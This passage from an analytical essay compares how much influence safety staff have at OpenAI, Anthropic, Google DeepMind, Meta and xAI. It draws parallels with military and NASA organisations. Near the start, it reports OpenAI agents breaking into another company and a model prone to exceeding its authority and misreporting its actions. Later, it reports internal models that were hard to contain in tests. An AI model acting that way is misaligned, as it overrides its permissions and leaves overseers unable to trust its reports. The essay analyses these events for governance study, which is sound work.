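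However, GPT-6.1 was apparently close to release when OpenAI abandoned it. Closer cooperation should eventually help researchers find such faults earlier and so lead to fewer late cancellations, though eleven weeks was probably too short for that. The experiment with internal auditors also gives reason to expect the opposite effect, since auditors who reported to management leaned towards what management wanted. If safety findings began to change OpenAI's training plans more often than they did before July, including in quiet periods, the merger would look like the cause.

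After the trouble with GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI had also promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and deception was one of the faults Jain named. The promise came before the merger, the Hugging Face incident and Jain's appointment. OpenAI's newer, legally required framework would have helped less, because the company describes most of the framework's risk levels for losing control of a model as exploratory. But the earlier promise doesn't explain how strictly OpenAI applied it in 2026.

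The incidents explain the timing best. Two months after its agents broke into another company, OpenAI had a new model that was more likely than the last to exceed its authority and misreport what it had done. A second break-in would have been terrible publicity, and OpenAI was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Even customers with no interest in AI safety would dislike an agent that uses their apps without permission and misreports it. Outside pressure and OpenAI's commercial interests therefore both favoured what the safety staff wanted.

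The planned share listing is a weaker part of this explanation because it could have pushed OpenAI either way. Investors may worry about scandals, but they also like new products. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI described the changes to Preparedness as streamlining before the listing, so the listing plans may have caused the safety teams to lose a unit and also helped them stop a model's release.

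Most likely, the incidents raised the standard a model had to meet, and the safety staff had the tests to show that GPT-6.1 did not meet it. Losing their separate line evidently did not prevent this, which is evidence against a simple version of the status theory. It is weaker evidence against Rosen's argument, which was mainly about groups that have to win without the help of an emergency.

Past test results could help check this account. If OpenAI had earlier released models that did worse than their predecessors on the same two tests, its standard probably rose in the summer of 2026. If it had always held such models back, the incidents would explain less of the decision and its ordinary procedures would explain more. A harder test will come if a model fails by a similar margin when the break-in is no longer recent and a competitor has just released a better model.

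## Anthropic: a company led by people from safety research

Paul Christiano gained authority over OpenAI only after leaving it. Seven of his former colleagues gained authority over an AI lab sooner, by founding Anthropic in 2021 and leading it themselves. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety and also did not trust them to control such a powerful technology. Some added that Altman and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had fallen out personally.

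People with a background in safety research hold higher posts at Anthropic than at any other leading AI lab. If high rank gives safety work influence, the effect should be easiest to see there.

### Founders, officers and trustees

Amodei recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he began working on AI's risks in 2016, when he helped write an early list of the field's research problems. He later became vice-president of research at OpenAI, where his sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president, was vice-president for safety and policy.

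The founders had also built some of OpenAI's most powerful models. Amodei led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, both physicists, helped work out scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. This work earned them the respect of people who build models, much as commanding a battleship earned Moffett the respect of admirals. It also makes Anthropic an imperfect test, because its leaders might have reached the top of an AI company without doing any safety work.

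Kaplan and McCandlish have taken turns as Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. McCandlish held the post first, while he was chief technology officer. Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. By November 2026 McCandlish had the job again.

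The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping this post. The officer and the chief executive both had a part in approving training and releases. The officer also checked major contracts against the policy, oversaw the resources for carrying it out, and handled reports from staff who thought the company had broken it.

It would be hard to exclude a co-founder from a launch meeting, the way the special operations command excluded the staff of the assistant secretary who was supposed to oversee it. But the officer's other job was to help improve the models, and he owned a large stake in the company that sold them. NASA's official in Houston had a similar conflict because he assessed his own work before each shuttle launch, though he had much less power. Under Anthropic's arrangement, safety rules have a strong advocate if the officer believes in them,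 but little protection if he changes his mind.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to provide some of that protection. Anthropic set it up in 2023 with trustees who have no financial stake in the company, and gave it the right to appoint one of five directors at first and a majority later. Christiano was one of the first trustees. The trust's early choices for the board were Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Anthropic added Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). None of these three executives built his career in safety research.

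Critics doubt that the trust has much power. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the founders reserved majority control over the board when the company listed its shares in November 2026, though the trust can still override the company on safety, including by stopping a release. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute objected that the trustees have no authority over daily decisions. Most boards don't either, and this matters less if the trustees hear about problems in time. In April, the company had promised them regular briefings. There appears to be no public record of the trust stopping a model, whereas Kolter has testified that OpenAI's safety committee asked for two delays.

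Below the founders, Anthropic has attracted safety researchers from its competitors. Jan Leike joined in 2024 to lead alignment work, within weeks of leaving OpenAI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed that August to concentrate on alignment, but left after about six months. Amodei writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the employers they turned down that this was the reason. He says those employers then become much more interested in the practice. As chief executive, he has an incentive to believe this, but his account fits Rosen's view that able people go where their specialty has a future.

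### Stricter safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic first applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy requires them for any model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this. It said it applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that ability, as it had for earlier models.

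The safeguards combined tighter security for the model's weights with filters that blocked dangerous requests from users and dangerous answers from the model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model elsewhere. Anthropic had outlined both safeguards in October 2024, according to its public policy log (Anthropic, 2026). In January 2025 its researchers published tests of the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers*, whose first author was Mrinank Sharma. The version they tested made a model about 24 percent more expensive to run and slightly increased the number of harmless requests that were blocked.

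Safety staff clearly changed what Anthropic sold. They designed the tests, built the filters and had them ready in time, so the company could launch the model without breaking its policy.

The policy probably helped a great deal. Its original version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI. Under that commitment, Anthropic needed the filters to sell its next model, so even a manager unconcerned about biological weapons had a reason to pay for them. The filters therefore had both formal authority and commercial usefulness behind them, although people from safety research had written the rule.

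OpenAI adopted similar safeguards for its ChatGPT agent about two months later, although safety researchers did not lead the company. Anthropic's example may have made this easier, but perhaps any large lab would have acted once its models were good enough at biology.

### A promise to pause, and how it changed

Anthropic has revised the policy many times since 2023.

| In force from | Version | Main changes |
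|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Sets safety levels and promises a pause if protections are not ready |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Lengthens the interval between tests from three months to six and allows more flexibility |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and splits the one for automated AI research in two |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Narrows the security standard for Level 3 |
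| February 2026 | 3.0 | Rewrites the policy, dropping the original pause promise and adding regular risk reports |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Clarifies the threshold for AI research and says that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | Lets the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

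Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, as Anthropic's policy page (2026) records.

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted some small breaches of version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving some basic techniques out of others. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed better ways to check its own compliance. SaferAI, a non-profit that grades labs' safety frameworks, lowered Anthropic's score because version 2.0 replaced some precise thresholds with vaguer ones. Both had a point, because a precise rule written in 2023 could easily measure the wrong thing by 2024, but outsiders have to take the company's word that it is following a vague one.

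The change in May 2025 was smaller and harder to defend. Eight days before Opus 4 came out, Anthropic decided that Level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. It called this a minor revision. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, objected that the company had weakened the standard just before having to meet it. Protecting weights from a company's own researchers is difficult because they need access to do their work. No public evidence shows whether Anthropic's security staff asked for the change or argued against it, so it is hard to judge their influence from this case.

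Version 3.0 mattered much more. Earlier versions promised a pause regardless of what competitors did, although Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

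Kaplan told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. This is a serious argument, since a pause by the most careful company could leave the others in front, but the original promise was meant to hold despite competition. In place of that promise, Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026) offered more openness about how the company makes decisions. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that the change suggested safety methods were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that danger could now grow gradually, without any single moment that set off an alarm.

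Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it now had to rely on subjective judgements to be confident that a model had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage, which its rules did not require. At the same time, it was preparing to loosen those rules.

Sharma resigned on 9 February, the day before that report. He led the safeguards research team, whose work included defences against people using AI to make biological weapons. In a public letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation, which he said faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not describe a dispute or name a decision. He also said he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic and hoped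 to write and perhaps study poetry.

The letter is weak evidence that Sharma's team had lost an argument, since the team's best-known work was by then protecting Anthropic's products. It is better evidence that high status and a successful project did not make him want to stay. He did not link his departure to version 3.0, although the timing might suggest a connection.

### The August risk report

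Version 3.0 replaced some promises about what Anthropic would do with promises about what it would publish. The risk reports have won over some sceptics. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been wrong to doubt their value, because the company had voluntarily disclosed alarming information.

One threshold in the policy concerns AI speeding up AI research enough to double the rate at which models improve. A company that crosses it may have much less time to test each model before the next one arrives. METR had already argued, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that Anthropic's February report missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

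The August report did discuss a speed-up, but its public and private versions differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's account of the affair, compares their wording. METR had access to staff and confidential data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. The table shows how the assessments changed.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Assessment |
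|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI makes research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version | Best estimate just under 2, with more than 2 plausible |
| 5 November | METR's review | The July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |
| 9 November | Safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
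| 10 November | Filing for the share listing | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was technically consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it omitted how close to two that estimate was and how uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low.

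*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the two later documents can both be right, because one covers a single model and the other covers where the company expects its research to go. Still, Anthropic changed its position within five days of METR's review. METR may have persuaded the company, or lawyers may have wanted a more cautious statement in a document investors would rely on. Anthropic had already told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently, so METR probably didn't cause the whole change.

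Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

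McCandlish's reply shows why motives at Anthropic are so hard to judge. Someone trying to keep methods for building AI faster from spreading would black out the same paragraphs whether they were worried about dangerous AI or about losing profits to competitors.

### Models held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, many of which maintain important software, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before such abilities became common. It gave up any revenue from an immediate general release, but the partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, and news of a model too dangerous to sell to everyone was also good publicity. Anthropic's safety and security testers made the finding that led to the restriction, though nobody has published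 a record of anyone arguing for a wider release.

A lab gives up less than it seems to by withholding a model from the public if its own researchers can keep using it. METR's assessment covered a model that Anthropic never released but made available to most of its employees. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work in October. METR considered these estimates very loose evidence, but the models are obviously useful inside the company.

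A delay in training is a bigger sacrifice because it slows the lab's own research too. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks. He wanted time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, and said the delay could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

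Anthropic also assigned more people to safety work. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building and running models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. If those leaders later return to run research, time spent on safety will look like part of a promotion path. For now, the moves are mostly into safety, by people known for building models.

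Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one caused the delay. That would make it quite different from OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1, which followed a break-in by OpenAI's own agents. Rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption, and on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Such a discovery would be a good reason to guard the weights better. But a spokesperson had mentioned the training delay to Axios on 24 November, so the decision came before the rumours, though the discovery may have come earlier still.

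Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, adding roughly $70 billion to its value. Investors may have thought the delay would prevent an expensive accident, or they may have liked the rest of the news. Amodei could not have known how they would react. The rise shows that delaying a model doesn't always anger shareholders, which weakens the idea that a listed company cannot do it.

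The company also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later models. Amodei wants a law that would require perhaps 60 to 90 days. The shorter wait makes sense if a company that waited longer alone would fall behind, but Anthropic is again setting a limit according to what its competitors do.

### Staff who think the leaders are not listening

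Six days before Amodei's announcement, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

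Several employees at leading labs told Axios that their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some researchers feared that executives would choose profit over safety. If this is true of Anthropic, having safety researchers at the top has not ensured that people further down feel heard. But Axios did not separate the complaints by company or give the share of staff who agree.

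Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. It said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and gave the training delay as an example. This is a reasonable answer to people who would reserve the best models for internal use, and the delay gives it some support, but it doesn't answer people who think training should stop. Anthropic's alignment lead had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", so senior staff are evidently concerned too.

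Some staff have left over the same issue. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, spoke in November at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, where more than 100 people called for a ban on letting AI build more powerful AI on its own. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. A spokesperson said Anthropic was still trying to show that a company can both build AI carefully and succeed commercially. Growth may be one problem. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, but Anthropic now has more than 5,000 staff, and former employees said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

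### Two explanations for the same decisions

One explanation is that safety concerns are more likely to be heard when people who share them hold senior positions. Leaders who understand the research need less persuading, so they would be expected to sometimes give up something valuable before an accident or a regulator forces them to. The training delay fits this explanation well, as do the decisions to apply Level 3 to Opus 4 without proof that it was necessary and to let METR examine confidential data that could embarrass the company.

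The other explanation is that people who gain rank come to share the company's commercial aims. This predicts that rules will loosen when they are about to become expensive, that leaders will describe risks more mildly than their staff do, and that delays will be short enough to keep the company competitive. The weaker security standard in May 2025, the end of the unconditional promise to pause and the wording of the August report all fit. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Amodei at the share listing saying that an "obsession with safety" was in the company's DNA, but both explanations predict that remark.

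Another possibility is that the founders never changed their minds. Their plan was to build the most advanced models carefully and succeed commercially, which would push other companies to copy their precautions. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and concedes that it works better for the leading company and speeds up the field. In Rosen's terms, it is a theory of victory in which winning customers is part of the safety plan. Someone who sincerely believed in this plan in 2021 could have dropped the promise to pause in 2026 while still believing in it, and selling shares would hardly have changed the argument.

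The early record offers some evidence that Anthropic has changed. In 2022 it had a working version of Claude months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and held it back partly to avoid starting a race. It probably lost the chance to be first with a popular chatbot, which is a larger loss than six weeks of training is likely to be. By 2026, most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But the race had already started by then, so the same people with the same aims might reasonably have acted differently.

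Records of internal disputes would be the most useful evidence. If safety staff asked for a three-month delay and got six weeks, or if security staff opposed the May 2025 change, then high rank gave them less influence than it appears. If they got what they asked for, the critics are objecting to the judgement of Anthropic's safety staff, not their lack of influence. Rosen's main test, whether a specialty keeps winning after its first sponsor has gone, can't be applied yet because Amodei has run the company since it began.

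## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: three other arrangements

Shane Legg, like Anthropic's founders, worried about powerful AI before he helped start a company to build it. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and is now its chief AGI scientist. But Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so Legg works inside a very large company that other people run. At Meta and xAI, the founders, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, are still in control, but neither made his career in safety research.

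### Four councils at Google

In early 2026 Google had at least four bodies with some part in deciding whether its AI was safe.

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Approves releases of Google DeepMind's models |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Checks the lab's research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles, and advises teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Guards against extreme risks from future systems |
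| AGI Futures Council | Gives senior managers and Alphabet's board recommendations on the long-term effects of AGI |

The Launch Review forum holds the approval power, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). The Futures Council has the most senior members, drawn from Google's top management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, but it only advises.

Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the two councils as working closely together and mentions no right for either to stop a launch. Legg may not need one, since few managers would want to justify ignoring a co-founder. He is close to Rosen's ideal sponsor, although a respected sponsor can still lose an argument.

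### What the Frontier Safety Framework requires

Google DeepMind introduced its safety framework in May 2024 and published version 3.1 in April 2026. It centers on critical capability levels, abilities that could lead to severe harm without added protections. Testers look for early signs of these abilities and set an alert threshold below each critical level. If a model reaches that threshold, staff work out how close it is to the critical level and plan a response.

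A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an appropriate governance body must approve the safety case before general release, which gives that body written authority to block the release.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), however, lets the lab consider what other companies already offer when it judges the risk of misuse. If a competitor sells a model that is equally good at hacking and has few protections, Google DeepMind can conclude that releasing its own model would add little danger. This reasoning has some merit, but it means that a safety team at Google can lose an argument because of another company's decision. Anthropic's leaders reasoned similarly when they dropped their promise to pause.

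The framework is also stricter at launch than before it. It requires protections against misuse only when people outside the company will use the model. For models that could speed up AI research, the rules also cover high-risk uses inside Google, but they don't require those protections for further development. Security for the model's weights is a separate requirement. Safety staff worried about what a model might do during training would have to rely more on persuasion than on these rules.

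*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, welcomes several of the changes but calls the new governance section "thin" and objects that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement. Some of this dependence is hard to avoid. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* admits that estimates of the harm a model could do are highly uncertain because there is so little past experience. This uncertainty makes it very important who makes the judgement.

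### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish this kind of information. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming", but Google had still not published a card a week later.

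Google said in its defence that the March version was only experimental. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a later card, renamed that version from "Preview" to "Experimental". But anyone with a Gemini account could use it within days, so the label did little to limit the risk. The first card appeared about three weeks after the launch, and critics complained that it contained very little. Google's fuller documentation later disclosed the kind of finding the card was supposed to tell outsiders about: the model had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, though not the critical level.

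The dispute is weaker evidence about the safety team's influence than it might seem. Google says it did the tests, and either a weak safety team or a strong one that cared more about testing than paperwork could have produced a late document. It would be much more informative to know whether safety staff asked Google to wait for the card and whether anyone overruled them.

Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Alongside the launch, it published a report under the framework explaining why it considered the model safe to release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and several private evaluators had early access. Google says its own tests led it to add targeted protections. If so, safety staff influenced the model, though they are not known to have changed its launch date.

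Outside pressure could explain the better timing. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. European rules on documenting large models took effect that month, and California passed its own law in September. Safety staff may have wanted prompt reports all along, and managers may have agreed once the law required them.

A later model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind schedule by August 2026. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) listed the delay among Google's troubles in competing with OpenAI and Anthropic. The delay is not known to be related to safety.

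### A team moved to global affairs

Google announced on 5 August 2026 that Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, was giving up the post of chief executive (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took charge of the lab as a senior vice-president reporting to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that DeepMind was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step" in a longer trend.

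A few weeks later, news came that Google was moving its AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some staff feared the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they worried about losing access.

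In 2024 Google moved responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as it wrote in *Building for our AI future*. By that reasoning the 2026 move was a step backwards, though the two moves may not have involved all the same people.

Like the headquarters funding that the *Columbia* investigators wanted for NASA's safety staff, the move has the merit of separating the team from managers who have something to launch. But a lobbying division has its own reasons to dislike awkward findings, particularly ones that a regulator might ask to see, so the team has probably exchanged one conflict of interest for another. Which executive it reports to will matter less than whether it can still see models early and whether the Launch Review forum still waits for its advice.

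Rohin Shah, who leads research on AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, another senior safety researcher, were still there in mid-September. They wrote one of the first essays for the new DeepMind Institute, which studies how AGI could affect society. Legg runs the institute with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google.

凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, gives the essay's main argument. Shah and Dragan thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a worrying decline in how well people could follow its reasoning, and that competition might weaken companies' incentive to do better. They believed developers could keep making models more capable if they designed them to stay transparent. Legg said at about the same time that AI's abilities must not get ahead of safety, and that Dario Amodei's proposal to slow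 the release of the most advanced models was worth considering.

The institute gives these researchers a public platform and a close connection to a senior Google executive. But criticising a competitor's model is easier than holding back one's own. A better test of the researchers' influence would be whether Google held back a Gemini model that scored well on everything except the transparency that Shah and Dragan want.

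### The Pentagon contract

Google's safety and ethics staff also care about who uses its models. In April 2026 the company signed an agreement letting the US military use its AI, and several employees said publicly that they had resigned over it. *Why I left Google DeepMind* is one former employee's account of trying to stop such a deal from inside the company. The campaign initially aimed to end Google's sales of cloud computing to immigration and border agencies, and grew to oppose military contracts without limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The former employee wanted Google to keep its ethical commitments under pressure.

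Google's leaders had already changed those commitments in February 2025, when they dropped the AI principles' pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews DeepMind's collaborations against those principles, so it lost its clearest written ground for objecting to a military contract. Even a review body with senior chairs is in a weak position if the people it reviews can rewrite the standard.

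### Meta's automated reviews

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta and xAI among twelve developers that have published a safety framework. Meta's February 2025 framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised not to release a model it rated "high" risk until it had reduced the danger, and to stop developing one it rated "critical". Senior leaders would make the decisions, with advice from researchers inside and outside the company.

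In June 2025 Zuckerberg put Meta's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI companies. Wang's career had not been in safety research, although he had co-written a paper on superintelligence and national security with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Researchers who wanted to run the new division could see that the way to do so was to build a successful company or model.

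A separate organisation reviewed Meta's products for risks, including those to privacy and young users. It had grown after a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer regulator, required Meta to assess privacy risks before launches. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of these risk reviews. Product teams had needed a human reviewer's approval, but they would now usually fill in a questionnaire and get an immediate decision, along with any conditions they had to meet. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. That October it cut jobs in the risk organisation, saying automation had reduced the need for them.

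The change took work away from the reviewers, but they may have kept some influence. If risk specialists write the questionnaire and its conditions, they could affect thousands of launches without attending any meetings. OpenAI's automatic monitors work on a similar principle. The reviewers' influence depends largely on who decides that a product is low-risk, because product teams have a reason to describe their own work that way.

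Outsiders can follow Meta's decision about its chatbot rules better than its other decisions. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal rulebook, more than 200 pages long, that allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages a mistake and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

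Nobody outside Meta knows whether the ethicist read those passages closely or objected to them. Still, the rules went through even though someone with a senior ethics title had a formal part in the decision, and a reporter's questions were enough to make Meta change them. This suggests that putting an ethicist on the approval list is not sufficient.

### Grok under Elon Musk

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and sold it to SpaceX, which he also runs, in February 2026. He has warned about the dangers of AI for longer than most executives, and he chose Hendrycks as a safety adviser when the company started. But he has complained that competing chatbots refuse too much, and he has marketed Grok, xAI's chatbot, partly as one that refuses less.

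Hendrycks's influence is visible in xAI's framework of August 2025. It uses MASK, a test his centre developed with Scale AI to measure how often a model lies when pressured to. Under the framework, xAI could release a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 50 percent. Grok 4 passed with 43 percent. The rule is far more precise than Google's language about acceptable risk, and an outsider can check it, but a limit that permits lying in nearly half of cases would rarely stop a launch.

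xAI had released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, about six weeks before it published either the framework or the model's card. The launch came a day after Grok had posted praise for Hitler on X, Musk's social network. The company blamed changes to the instructions it gave the chatbot on X and said that the underlying model was not at fault. If that is right, delaying Grok 4 would not have fixed the problem. But it was the second such failure in two months. In May, Grok had brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI had said that somebody had bypassed its review process to change the instructions. It promised then to prevent unreviewed changes and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

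The clearest record concerns Grok's image editing. Around the end of 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, including children, to show them in underwear or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. In January 2026 xAI first limited the feature to paying users, then blocked edits that showed real people in revealing clothes. By that time Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California were investigating.

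CNN reported that month that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left, and that Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok's images. In February the Washington Post reported that the team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the image tools could produce illegal pictures. These accounts come largely from former staff or anonymous sources. If they are accurate, the staff found the problem in time but could not get the company to act, while governments that could block the product got changes within weeks.

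xAI is a poor test of promotion, because two or three people who stay for a year or so hardly have a career path to block. Musk's own wishes explain more. The company had a written framework and a well-known adviser, and a larger team with better prospects might have made its warnings harder to ignore, but it would still have needed to persuade the same man.

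## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Groups that controlled their own money and staff usually had influence, but no condition predicts influence in every case. The table compares 18 groups. It omits the studies of banks and internal auditors because each covers many organisations. "Top leader" means whoever ran the organisation itself, so a president or defence secretary who pressed a military service counts as outside pressure. "Unknown" means the evidence is missing or too thin to judge.

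| Case | Promotion path | Rank of the head | Reserved resources | Formal authority | Top leader's support | Outside pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US naval aviation, 1921–45 | Good from 1926 | Rear admiral | Own funds | Over aircraft design | Mixed | Strong, from Congress | Carriers became central after Pearl Harbor |
| British naval aviation, 1918–39 | Poor | Unknown | None; the RAF controlled purchases | Little | Unknown | Unknown | Fell behind |
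| US Army counterinsurgency, 1961–65 | Poor | Unknown | Unknown | President's orders | Weak | Strong, from Kennedy | New courses, old way of fighting |
| US Special Operations Command, from 1986 | Good | Four stars | Own budget | Over its purchases | Unknown | Strong, from Congress | Services could no longer starve it |
| Assistant secretary for special operations | Unknown | Senior civilian | Very few staff | Oversight only | Direct access; support unknown | Strong, from Congress | Weak oversight |
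| Joint duty, from 1986 | Set by law | No single head | None | Promotion rules | Services reluctant | Strong, from Congress | Better officers; effect on decisions unknown |
| US drone pilots, 2006–13 | Poor | No career drone generals | Unknown | None | Reluctant | Strong, from Gates and commanders | Many more patrols, few policy posts |
| Naval Reactors | Good in time | Captain, later admiral | Own laboratories | Strong | Often hostile | Strong, from Congress | Lasting control over reactors and officers |
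| NASA shuttle safety, to 2003 | Low prestige; figures unknown | Associate administrator | None; programmes paid | Signature before launch | Unknown | Repeated criticism | Did not challenge managers over *Columbia* |
| Aerospace Corporation | None in the Air Force | Outside company | Own staff and laboratories | Checks before launch | Unknown | Unknown | Fewer engineering errors |
| Google's Ethical AI team, 2020–21 | Unknown | Team leads | Unknown | None | Managers objected to its paper | Mostly came afterwards | Paper appeared; both leaders left |
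| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023–24 | Unknown | Co-founder | Promised but never controlled | None | Public promise, private refusals | Weak | Closed after ten months |
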